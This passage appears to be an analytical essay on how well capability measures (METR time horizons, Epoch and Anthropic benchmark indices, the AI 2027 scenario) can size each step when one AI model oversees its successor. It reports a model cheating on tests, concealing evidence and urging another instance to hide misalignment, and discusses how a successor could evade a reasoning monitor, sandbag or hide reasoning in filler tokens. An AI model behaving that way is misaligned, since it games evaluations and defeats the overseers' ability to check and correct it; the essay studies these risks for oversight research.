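Oversight can also get worse as time horizons get longer. On the 293-minute task, half of Opus 4.5's work is wrong, compared with 37% of Opus 4.6's. Suppose an overseer judges Opus 4.5's work correctly 90% of the time, whether the work is right or wrong. Then 10% of the work it accepts is wrong. With the same accuracy on Opus 4.6, that share would fall to about 6%. But if Opus 4.6's mistakes are subtler and the overseer's accuracy drops to 80%, nearly 13% of the accepted work is wrong, even though Opus 4.6 makes fewer mistakes.

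METR's method could measure this directly with some changes. Testers would give an overseer finished work on tasks of many lengths, for which the testers already know the correct verdicts, and fit a curve to how often the overseer judges correctly at each length. The result would be a checking horizon in the same units as the model's time horizon, so a developer could compare the two before trusting the next model. The method would still depend on someone knowing the right answers, and METR already has trouble finding people to complete its eight-hour tasks.

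## Cheating and unwritten reasoning as limits of time horizons

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview two months after releasing Opus 4.6. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of the model had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a person 16 hours or more.

A model usually passes all its attempts at a task or fails them all, so five tasks give METR little more information than five pass-or-fail results. A model that can do two of the five has a 40% success rate, and one that can do three has a 60% success rate. If METR fitted a curve to those five tasks alone, with a slope like that of Opus 4.6, the extra task would move the horizon from half the tasks' length to twice their length. That is about two doublings, more than the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. The other 223 tasks make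 the estimate steadier, but only if the pattern in shorter tasks continues in longer ones.

The shortage of long tasks also makes the intervals lopsided. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, so the top was 5.5 times the 12-hour estimate and the bottom less than half of it. Passes on medium-length tasks are good evidence against a short horizon, but evidence against a very long one has to come from tasks the model fails. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* attributes the wide interval to the small number of long tasks.

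If Opus 4.6's horizon was 12 hours, then 16 hours for Mythos Preview is a step of 0.4 doublings. The ends of METR's interval put the step anywhere from −0.5 to 2.2 doublings. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts the rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index over the same step into 2.86 doublings of the horizon. That gives 12 × 2<sup>2.86</sup> ≈ 87 hours, which is more than two working weeks and well outside METR's interval. The conversion may be wrong, since it assumes that the index and the horizon keep the same relation at lengths where METR had hardly any tasks. But METR's suite could not show which estimate was right, so a developer asking how big the step was would have had to choose between "at least 0.4 doublings" and "nearly three".

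### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR ran the suite on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent set-up. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment, or by using a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. The model's estimated time horizon depended mostly on how METR counted the attempts that involved cheating.

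| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. The highest estimate is 4.6 doublings above the lowest, or about three and a half times the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. GPT-5.6 Sol is slightly worse than Opus 4.6 under the standard method but 4.5 doublings better if cheating counts as success.

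None of the three treatments is clearly right. A cheating attempt doesn't show that the model would have failed an honest one, so counting it as a failure probably makes the horizon too short. Counting it as a success credits the model with days of engineering when it may only have found a flaw in the test. Leaving it out may also bias the estimate, because a model may cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest. In this case, excluding cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

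A modest amount of cheating can change the time horizon a lot because the fitted curves are shallow. In an invented example, a model makes 60 attempts at 16-hour tasks. It passes 18 honestly, cheats on 12 and fails 30. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 37.5% if METR drops those attempts and 50% if cheating counts as success. With a slope of 0.6 and no other data, the horizons are 3.9, 6.8 and 16 hours, a fourfold difference between the lowest and highest.

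All three figures also depend on METR having found the cheating. METR looks for suspicious runs by hand, by keyword search and with language models, and several people check each flagged run before anyone changes its score. A successful run with undetected cheating counts as an ordinary pass. METR also thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another team testing the same model could find a different rate.

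METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the post. It says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The judgement seems reasonable, but a bootstrapping developer couldn't rely on the same reasoning. The developer most needs a warning when a step is unusually large, and an estimate based on the trend assumes a step of about the usual size.

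### When the measured model affects the measurement

Unlike training compute, a time horizon depends on how the model behaves in testing, and a model can change the result unintentionally. METR's standard method counts passes obtained by cheating as failures, so a model could also deliberately lower its time horizon by cheating openly, without holding back.

This complicates bootstrapping because somebody has to find the cheating. If the trusted predecessor reads the successor's runs, the measured step depends on the predecessor judging the successor correctly, which is the ability the measurement was supposed to help predict. The bigger the step, the more the predecessor is likely to miss. Developers can reduce the problem by fixing faults in the tests first and having people review a sample of unflagged runs, though reviewing long runs is slow.

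METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed things overtly enough for people to notice. It takes this as a sign that OpenAI would also have caught more serious tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. METR gives some of the credit to OpenAI for monitoring its internal use of the model and for not training against the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Penalising a model for what it writes there pressures it to conceal its intentions.

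For the same reason, a well-behaved successor would be hard to interpret. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer of these tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which the model tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. If the next model had almost no detected cheating, all three treatments would give nearly the same horizon and the measurement would look much better. But the model could be either honest or good at hiding its cheating, and METR thinks outside testers cannot tell which before release without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

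### Longer tasks and weaker judgement

METR addressed saturation in its November 2026 update by adding tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take people about one working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra had forecast a median horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, with about a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours.

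A doubling time of 3.6 months means about tenfold growth a year, compared with about 3.3-fold under METR's original estimate of seven months. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, written when METR revised its figures early in 2026, expected the pace to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of computing budgets. The November figure shows no slowdown so far. The update by Kinniment and colleagues also models a measure separate from time horizons, labelled MCI.

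Longer tasks make the human timings matter more, and a bigger suite doesn't fix the problems with those timings. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts, which METR does not do, raises the horizons by 28–47%, and that including the uncertainty in the human times widens the horizons' intervals by 14%. The timings may also be biased in a way that only METR has the data to test. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the longest tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional. The best models' horizons would then be too low, and the true growth could be faster than the chart shows.

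The update also included tasks that call for judgement, on which the models did much worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

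The likely reason is the way developers train models. Reinforcement learning needs a signal of success, which a computer can supply in programming and mathematics by checking the answer. It is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with the choice of a research direction. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, finds faster progress on three measures, all mostly about programming or mathematics, and cautions that tasks with less checkable answers may not have sped up as much. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch also tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

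*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at an 80% success rate, the horizons people extrapolate for current models are 33 times as long as those OpenAI has seen in its internal use of AI, and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half of progress at the current rate. This doesn't show that METR mismeasured anything, because Naam used horizons converted from Epoch's index rather than METR's own measurements, and the companies' work is messier than METR's tasks. But alignment research is probably more like the companies' work than METR's tasks.

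The two judgement tasks also resemble the job of an overseer, who has to devise tests that would expose a bad model and decide whether an argument for a model's safety is sound. If models' ability to complete long tasks keeps improving faster than their judgement, each model will have to assess longer work from its successor without a matching improvement in judgement. The same number of doublings in time horizon would then be harder to oversee each time. People can supply the judgement for now, but they are much slower than the models whose work they would be judging.

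### Horizons without written reasoning

METR's time horizon covers everything a model can do, including what it works out in writing. Overseers who read that writing have particular reason to worry about what the model can work out without it. In the interview *The most important graph in AI right now*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said models are "really not very good at reasoning, except for out loud in English", which people can monitor, but that this may change.

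Greenblatt measured this in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025) by having models answer easy maths problems immediately, without writing any reasoning, and fitting a time horizon with METR's method. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and horizons of this kind had been doubling about every nine months. Opus 4.5, with reasoning allowed, estimated how long each problem would take a typical participant in the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Greenblatt thought these estimates looked roughly reasonable, but nobody timed people on the problems.

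The table extends both trends from the measured values for Opus 4.5.

| | METR's horizon | Horizon without written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of task | Mostly software | Easy maths |
| Opus 4.5 | 293 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Doubling time | 3.6 months | 9 months |
| Growth in a year | About 10-fold | About 2.5-fold |
| One year on | About 49 hours | About 9 minutes |
| Two years on | About 500 hours | About 22 minutes |

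METR's horizon doubles about 3.3 times a year and the horizon for unwritten reasoning about 1.3 times, so the ratio between them quadruples every year. At that rate, it would rise from about 84 to more than 1,300 in two years. The levels aren't strictly comparable, because the tasks and the sources of the human times differ. The growth rates are safer to compare, although the slower one comes from a single researcher's tests on one kind of problem.

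Greenblatt calls the ability to reason opaquely a key risk factor for scheming. To deceive its overseer, a successor would have to work out what the overseer checks, which lies would pass and how to keep its story consistent over a long task. If it can do that much reasoning only in writing, an overseer that reads the writing has a chance of catching it. The overseer could then give the successor quite long tasks that the overseer couldn't do itself.

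This can reverse the ranking of two steps. For example, with invented numbers, a model might have an ordinary horizon of 12 hours and a horizon of 4 minutes without written reasoning. One successor raises the ordinary horizon to 96 hours but leaves the unwritten one at 4 minutes. Another raises the ordinary horizon only to 24 hours but the unwritten one to 32 minutes. On METR's chart, the first step is three doublings and the second is one. An overseer who relies on reading the reasoning may well consider the second successor more dangerous, because it could do the equivalent of half an hour of human thinking about whether a lie would go undetected, without writing any of that thinking down.

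The unwritten horizon would take about three years to grow from 3.5 minutes to an hour if it doubled every nine months, and about 15 months if it grew as fast as METR's horizon. A developer who relies on readable reasoning therefore needs to know whether the slower rate is likely to last.

### What could make the unwritten horizon misleading

A change in model design could abruptly end the slower rate. Redwood Research warns that some designs could make written reasoning much less useful for monitoring, and *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, also from Redwood, offers a way to measure this risk. It builds on a definition by Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They treat a model's work as a network of calculations, each depending on earlier ones, and look for the longest chain that never passes through something people can read, such as a word of written reasoning.

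In a standard transformer, this chain can't get much longer than the model's stack of layers. In a model with 100 layers, a calculation in one layer can feed only higher layers, whether for the same word or a later one, so after about 100 steps the model has to write the result as a word before it can build on it further. If a developer lets the top layer pass its internal state straight back to the bottom, and the model does this 1,000 times before it writes anything, the longest unreadable chain is about 100,000 steps. The standard design would do about as much calculation in writing 1,000 words, but an overseer could read all of them.

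Unlike a time horizon, a model's opaque serial depth is something a developer can calculate from the design before training. It is only a proxy, because it limits how much hidden step-by-step work is possible but doesn't measure how well the model uses that capacity, so two models of equal depth could have quite different unwritten horizons. Still, a sudden rise in depth would be a reason to distrust any forecast based on doublings every nine months. Redwood Research wants companies to disclose how far their designs allow hidden reasoning and communication.

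Training could also lengthen the unwritten horizon without a change in model design. Hagendorff (2025) tested how large a reasoning leap models can make between one token and the next, and argues that reinforcement learning on written reasoning teaches them to avoid such leaps and spread small steps over many tokens. The unwritten horizon may therefore be short partly because of this training, and a developer who rewarded quick answers, perhaps only to save money, might lengthen it faster than the past trend suggests.

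A model's written output may also not contain its reasoning. Some models solve more maths problems without written reasoning if the question is followed by meaningless filler, such as counting from 1 to 300. The most likely explanation is that the extra tokens give the model more room for parallel calculation. They don't let it reason through more steps in sequence, but an overseer reading them would see only numbers. A model could in principle do the same while writing sentences that look like ordinary reasoning. A test in which the model must answer immediately would miss that ability.

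Human time can also be an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. On METR's software tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. An unwritten horizon of 3.5 minutes is near the bottom of that range. Nobody seems to have checked whether easy maths has a similar flat stretch. If it does, a small gain in ability could raise the horizon from a few minutes to half an hour. The jump would look more alarming than it was, and the slow growth so far would be a poor basis for predicting when it might come.

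An accurate unwritten horizon for maths might still be a poor guide to deception. A model that had learned to flatter its overseer or underperform on certain tests could do so out of habit, without planning. A model could also spread deception over a long task through many small choices, each needing no more than a moment's unwritten reasoning. Written reasoning helps least with honest mistakes, because a successor can write out every step and the overseer can still miss the wrong one.

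The ordinary horizon also determines how much reasoning there is to read. A model working on a task that would take a person a week can write far more reasoning than one working on a five-hour task, too much for people to read closely. The overseer would have to read a sample or have another model read it. If that other model is the predecessor, it has to recognise deceptive reasoning by its more capable successor in a very long text, and neither horizon measures how often it would succeed.

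## Benchmark indices and the speed-up measured at Anthropic

METR's task suite ran out of hard tasks, as most AI tests do. Individual benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. A test that is far too hard doesn't separate models well either, because they all score close to 0%. A benchmark index avoids both problems by combining tests of different difficulty.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method relies on models with scores on more than one test, as three maths tests from Epoch's data illustrate. GSM8K consists of school word problems, the OTIS Mock AIME imitates the AIME competition, and FrontierMath tests advanced mathematical reasoning.

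| Model | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 98 | 17% | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 116 | 82% | 3% | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 126 | 91% | 7% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | – | 7% | 1% |
| o3 | 144 | – | 84% | 10% |

Llama 2 7B and o3 have no test in common here, but they can be compared through the models between them. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored 7% on the Mock AIME, so the four-point difference between them comes from other tests.

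### From test scores to a capability difference

The index assumes that a model's score on a test follows this equation:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and the slope α sets how sharply the test separates models. The logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>), turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Solving for the capability gives

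*C* − *D* = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

Suppose a test has a slope of 0.1, and model P scores 50% on it while model Q scores 75%. P is level with the test's difficulty, because ln(0.5/0.5) is 0. Q is ln(0.75/0.25)/0.1 = 11 points above it, so Q is 11 points more capable than P, whatever the test's difficulty. If a third model, R, scores 95%, it is 29 points above the test's difficulty, so the step from Q to R is 18 points.

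The actual index fits all models and tests together. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 tests, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that predicted these scores most closely.

In the example, the step from Q to R is larger than the step from P to Q only because of the assumed curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a clipped linear curve, a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. On that curve, capability rises in proportion to the score, so the step from P to Q (25 percentage points) is larger than the step from Q to R (20 points).

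The two curves fit the data almost equally well. In a check that repeatedly held back a tenth of the scores and predicted them from the rest, the logistic curve had an R² of 0.864 and the clipped linear curve 0.868.

Lewis accepts that changing the curve for every test would leave the overall climb of the index much the same, and finds that ECI scores have a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' simple rank order. But it would change comparisons between individual steps, such as whether the step from Gemini 3 to 3.1 is larger than the one from o3 to o3 pro. Those comparisons matter little to someone charting years of progress, but they are what matters to a developer trying to measure one capability step.

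### Item response theory and its assumptions

The equation comes from item response theory, which testers developed mainly for exams and psychological tests. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) adapts the theory by treating each task as an exam question and each AI system as a person taking the exam. The basic version of the theory gives each question a difficulty, a discrimination (the slope) and a chance of guessing correctly.

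Epoch's index uses a model's average score on each benchmark instead of its answers to individual questions, because those answers are unpublished for many benchmarks. This lets Epoch include far more benchmarks, but it makes the result depend on how people group questions into benchmarks. If someone split one benchmark into two similar halves, its questions would count about twice as much.

The theory offers a meaningful interval only if every test has the same slope. The equation then becomes the Elo formula with the test as the opponent, and a given gain in capability multiplies a model's odds of a right answer by the same factor on every test. Real tests have different slopes, so the factor varies. A gain of ten points multiplies the odds by 2.7 on a test with a slope of 0.1, and by 7.4 on one with a slope of 0.2. Lewis adds that even tests with identical slopes would measure only how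 well models answer benchmark questions.

The fit also doesn't determine the scale's zero or unit. For example, doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope gives the same predictions. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one test, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, usually rounded to 2.7. Epoch AI later rescaled the index so that the two models score 130 and 150. This reduced GPT-5's lead from 46% to 15% although neither model had changed, so percentage differences between index scores are meaningless. Absolute differences can still be compared across the two scales, since one old unit equals about 24 new points.

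Epoch describes the index as linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Epoch doesn't claim that other things people care about are linear in ECI points. When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues had found that capability on the original scale predicted the logarithm of the horizon with an R² of 0.85.

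The uncertainty in a single score can be as large as a typical step. Epoch gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which is wider than the five points that make up a doubling. Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* has since changed the method to give better-justified uncertainty and allow direct comparisons between models, which a developer needs to size a step.

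Very new tests, which are needed to separate the strongest models, cause another problem. Few models do well on them, so most scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think the fit probably overestimates how hard these tests are.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis builds its index by averaging test scores, with weights that it chooses. Averaging assumes that capability rises linearly with the score on each test, so going from 50% to 55% adds as much as going from 90% to 95%, while on the logistic curve the second gain is nearly four times as large. An average is easier to understand and requires no fitting. But every model has to take every test, and the average can't exceed 100%. As tests saturate, the publisher has to replace them, and the new scores can't be compared with the old ones.

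### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Anthropic uses its own version of the index, called AECI, which adapts Epoch's code and adds Anthropic's own tests. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores connect the internal tests with Epoch's public ones, so AECI and ECI scores aren't directly comparable.

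To detect a speed-up, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores of its best models over time, one before a chosen date and one after, and divides the second slope by the first. AECI can also measure a single step. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted one line through eight of its models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above this line, equal to about five months of progress at that rate. Opus 4.7, which came out later, scored one point above the line, within the margin of error.

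For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outside researchers with access to Anthropic's internal data examined the trend. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025.

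| What METR estimated | Speed relative to the earlier period | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% interval) |
| The same, under other analysis choices | – | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI with all developers' models included | 1.4 times | – |
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times | About 1.3 to 3 |

The main estimate implies that Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

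METR's figure also includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. These models rule out a single jump in progress at Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks one could argue for that pattern from the public models alone. Mowshowitz also notes that an earlier system card had put the speed-up at about 1.7.

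For bootstrapping, a single jump means one unusually large step followed by ordinary ones. A steeper trend measures progress per year rather than per model, so its effect on step size depends on how often Anthropic builds successors. If Anthropic builds them at the same intervals as before, each step is nearly twice as large. If it builds them almost twice as often, the steps stay the same size, but each overseer has about half as long to check its successor.

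The 1.9 also depends on the assumed curve. Because it is a ratio of two slopes, it doesn't change with the scale's zero or unit, so it would be the same on Epoch's old and new scales. But it does change if a different curve stretches one part of the scale more than another. This may matter more for recent models, because METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and the logistic curve and the straight line differ most near 100%.

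### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but says this judgement is substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, and thinks other factors probably influenced the speed-up when it began in late 2025. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

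If AI is the main cause of the speed-up, Cotra calculates, the estimate would imply that Anthropic's researchers are improving efficiency two to three times as fast as before. With training compute growing at its old rate, gains in efficiency have to supply all of the extra progress in effective compute. If the two had previously contributed equally, efficiency would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double.

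Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the pace of research grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it with no extra computing power requires nine times as much labour. A two- to threefold increase in pace therefore corresponds to four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the present labour figure to perhaps ten times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. The two figures are close, but both are rough, and the first depends heavily on the assumed model.

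METR's reasons for crediting AI are mostly unpublished. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic says it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. METR could not publish important intermediate measurements, its estimates of algorithmic progress, or the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain about it.

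Readers can therefore partly check the AECI trend, but they have to trust METR about its cause. METR accepts that this requires more trust than is ideal. It says Anthropic provided free use of Anthropic's models but didn't pay for the assessment. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) still finds the central result significant, but notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

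### Whether progress sped up in 2024

A longer dispute concerns an earlier speed-up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the index became 90% faster in April 2024 and growth in METR's time horizons became 40% faster that October. The two measures are built from different tests, so their agreement looks like good confirmation that something changed.

Lewis suspects that the two measures share a flaw. People design benchmarks to tell current models apart, so the tests change as the models do. From 2024 onwards, most new tests covered maths, programming and multi-step reasoning, the strengths of reasoning models, which are trained to write out long chains of thought. Adding many such tests gives those skills more weight in the index, so the models that have them appear to pull ahead.

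The new tests also separate models more sharply. In Epoch's fit, Lewis finds that tests released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, and about twice as steep when the fit omits a term that keeps slopes small. The equation gives each test its own slope, which in principle accounts for this, but only if every test follows a curve of the same shape. Suppose a model goes from 50% to 90% on a new test whose true slope is 0.2, a capability gain of 11 points. If the fit puts the slope at 0.15, the same improvement counts as almost 15 points. Several such errors in the same year could look like an acceleration.

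METR's suite could produce the same illusion at the point where its short tasks give way to longer ones. The best models passed that point, which comes at about a quarter of all tasks completed, near the time when the trend steepened. Their scores could therefore have risen faster even if their ability improved steadily. Lewis calls this explanation consistent with the data but far from conclusive.

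Ho and colleagues' own tests are another reason for caution. Their method found a break in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But when they ran it on simulated data with no acceleration, it still found one 38% of the time on average.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted eight growth curves to each of four measures and checked how well each curve predicted the performance of later models. ECI, METR's horizon and an index built only from maths questions all showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit was usually a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning models improving two to three times as fast after an initial jump. The result held across four ways of choosing which models to include.

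The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted its whole history best. Epoch suggests that developers haven't aimed their recent training at such restricted conditions. It also warns that its WeirdML V2 data covers only about a year before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a break in the trend.

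Lewis thinks the exception supports the other explanation, because WeirdML V2 is a single test with a gentle slope and so has no join where a false acceleration could appear. Lewis also points out that the only pre-2024 maths test in Epoch's index has a slope 30–40% lower than the later ones, so that index could contain the same distortion, perhaps in a milder form.

WeirdML V2 can't distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict its result. A better check, which a commenter proposed to Lewis, would be to score each model using only tests that existed before it. If the speed-up still appeared, Lewis's explanation would be much weaker.

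Epoch's explanation also has a problem with timing. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a forum analysis, places the change before OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and finds several models without written reasoning already following the faster trend. Epoch dates the change in the index to April 2024, which is also before that release. One participant suggests that reinforcement learning had already improved models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet before they produced long chains of thought.

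The break in 2024 doesn't directly affect METR's estimate for Anthropic, because the comparison period begins that March. But the same problem could arise again, since Anthropic wrote most of the tests in AECI and presumably writes new ones to tell its newest models apart. METR's 95% interval would not cover the resulting error, and outsiders would need the tests' slopes and dates to look for it.

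### A second dimension of ability

The index also assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, which works fairly well for most tests. Ho and colleagues' predictions had an average R² of 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40.

The index's prediction errors differ by developer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google DeepMind optimise for different skills.

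Greg Burnham used nearly the same data to look for the few underlying dimensions that explain most of the variation in scores. The first was close to general capability. Burnham called the second "Claudiness", a combination of strong programming with weaker vision and maths that is common in Claude models.

The choice of tests in an index partly determines how large a step looks. If a successor improves only at programming, its score rises more when the index contains many programming tests. AECI is especially exposed to this effect, because the company that trains the models also chooses most of the tests.

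Epoch publishes separate indices for software engineering, maths and cybersecurity, and a model can score 160 on the maths index and 155 overall. A developer could use separate indices to see which abilities had improved from one model to the next. For bootstrapping, the most useful index would measure how well a model judges another model's work, which none of Epoch's three indices does.

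## Speed and number of copies in the AI 2027 scenario

A benchmark index measures what one copy of a model can do. A developer with more chips can run ten times as many copies, or run each copy faster, and get much more research done while the index stays the same. AI 2027, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, gives figures for changes in the number and speed of copies across model generations. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research, and each model helps to oversee the next.

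The scenario measures each generation by the number of copies running, their speed compared with a person, and the quality of each copy's work. The distinction comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes three ways a system could far outperform people. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom thought collectives do best on problems that split easily into parts, and that in some kinds of work no number of ordinary minds can replace an exceptional one.

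### Agent-3 and Agent-4

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 in March 2027, which together equal 50,000 copies of the best human coder working 30 times as fast. A footnote puts the ratio at about eight copies per coder, though the main figures imply four. By September, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed.

| | Agent-3, March | Agent-4, September | Increase |
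|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 200,000 | 300,000 | 1.5× |
| Speed compared with a person | 30× | 50× | 1.7× |
| Copies × speed | 6 million | 15 million | 2.5× |
| Quality of one copy | Superhuman at coding, weaker at choosing what to study | Better at AI research than any person | – |
| Algorithmic progress compared with no AI help | 4× | 50× | 12.5× |

The last row is the research multiplier. A multiplier of 4 means that OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in four weeks without AI. Computing power still grows at its usual pace and accounts for about half of normal progress, so a multiplier of 4 roughly doubles overall progress. METR estimated a similar doubling at Anthropic in October 2026, although its comparison period already included some help from AI.

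Copies and speed together rise 2.5-fold while the multiplier rises 12.5-fold, so most of the step from Agent-3 to Agent-4 must come from quality. Some of the rise happens before Agent-4 exists, since the multiplier reaches 10 by June, by which time Agent-3 has had further training and is running 50,000 more copies. Even so, a developer who counted only copies and speed would have thought the step modest.

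Training compute would give a smaller figure still. The scenario's *Compute Forecast* supplement starts from 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations for Agent-2 and adds 10<sup>28</sup> each for Agent-3 and Agent-4. If these amounts accumulate, raw training compute rises by only a third between Agent-3 and Agent-4. Effective compute would rise much more, because the algorithms improve so quickly.

The supplement lists more copies than the scenario, 300,000 in the first quarter of 2027 and 500,000 in the third, but the same multipliers for those quarters, 4 and 50. In the fourth quarter, copies and speed each rise by about 20%, while the multiplier rises from 50 to 2,000. The multiplier therefore depends very little on the number of copies.

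### How labour becomes a research multiplier

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, explain where the multipliers come from. Their main example is an AI as good as the company's best researcher, 30 times as fast, and running in 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers. They build its multiplier in four steps:

1. Every researcher works 30 times as fast. Experiments don't speed up, so each hour of thought gets a thirtieth of the computing power. Informal polls of researchers led Kokotajlo and Lifland to guess that this would cut progress to 22% of what the extra speed would otherwise allow. That gives 30 × 0.22, or about 7.
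2. The number of researchers rises 30-fold, which they guess is worth a factor of 3.
3. Every researcher becomes as good as the best one, for a factor of 2.5. Eight current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had given a median of 6.25 for the difference between a company of all-best and one of all-median researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland counted half of that effect on a multiplicative scale (2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25).
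4. The copies share blind spots that a varied human team would not, which multiplies progress by somewhere between 0.28 and 0.95.

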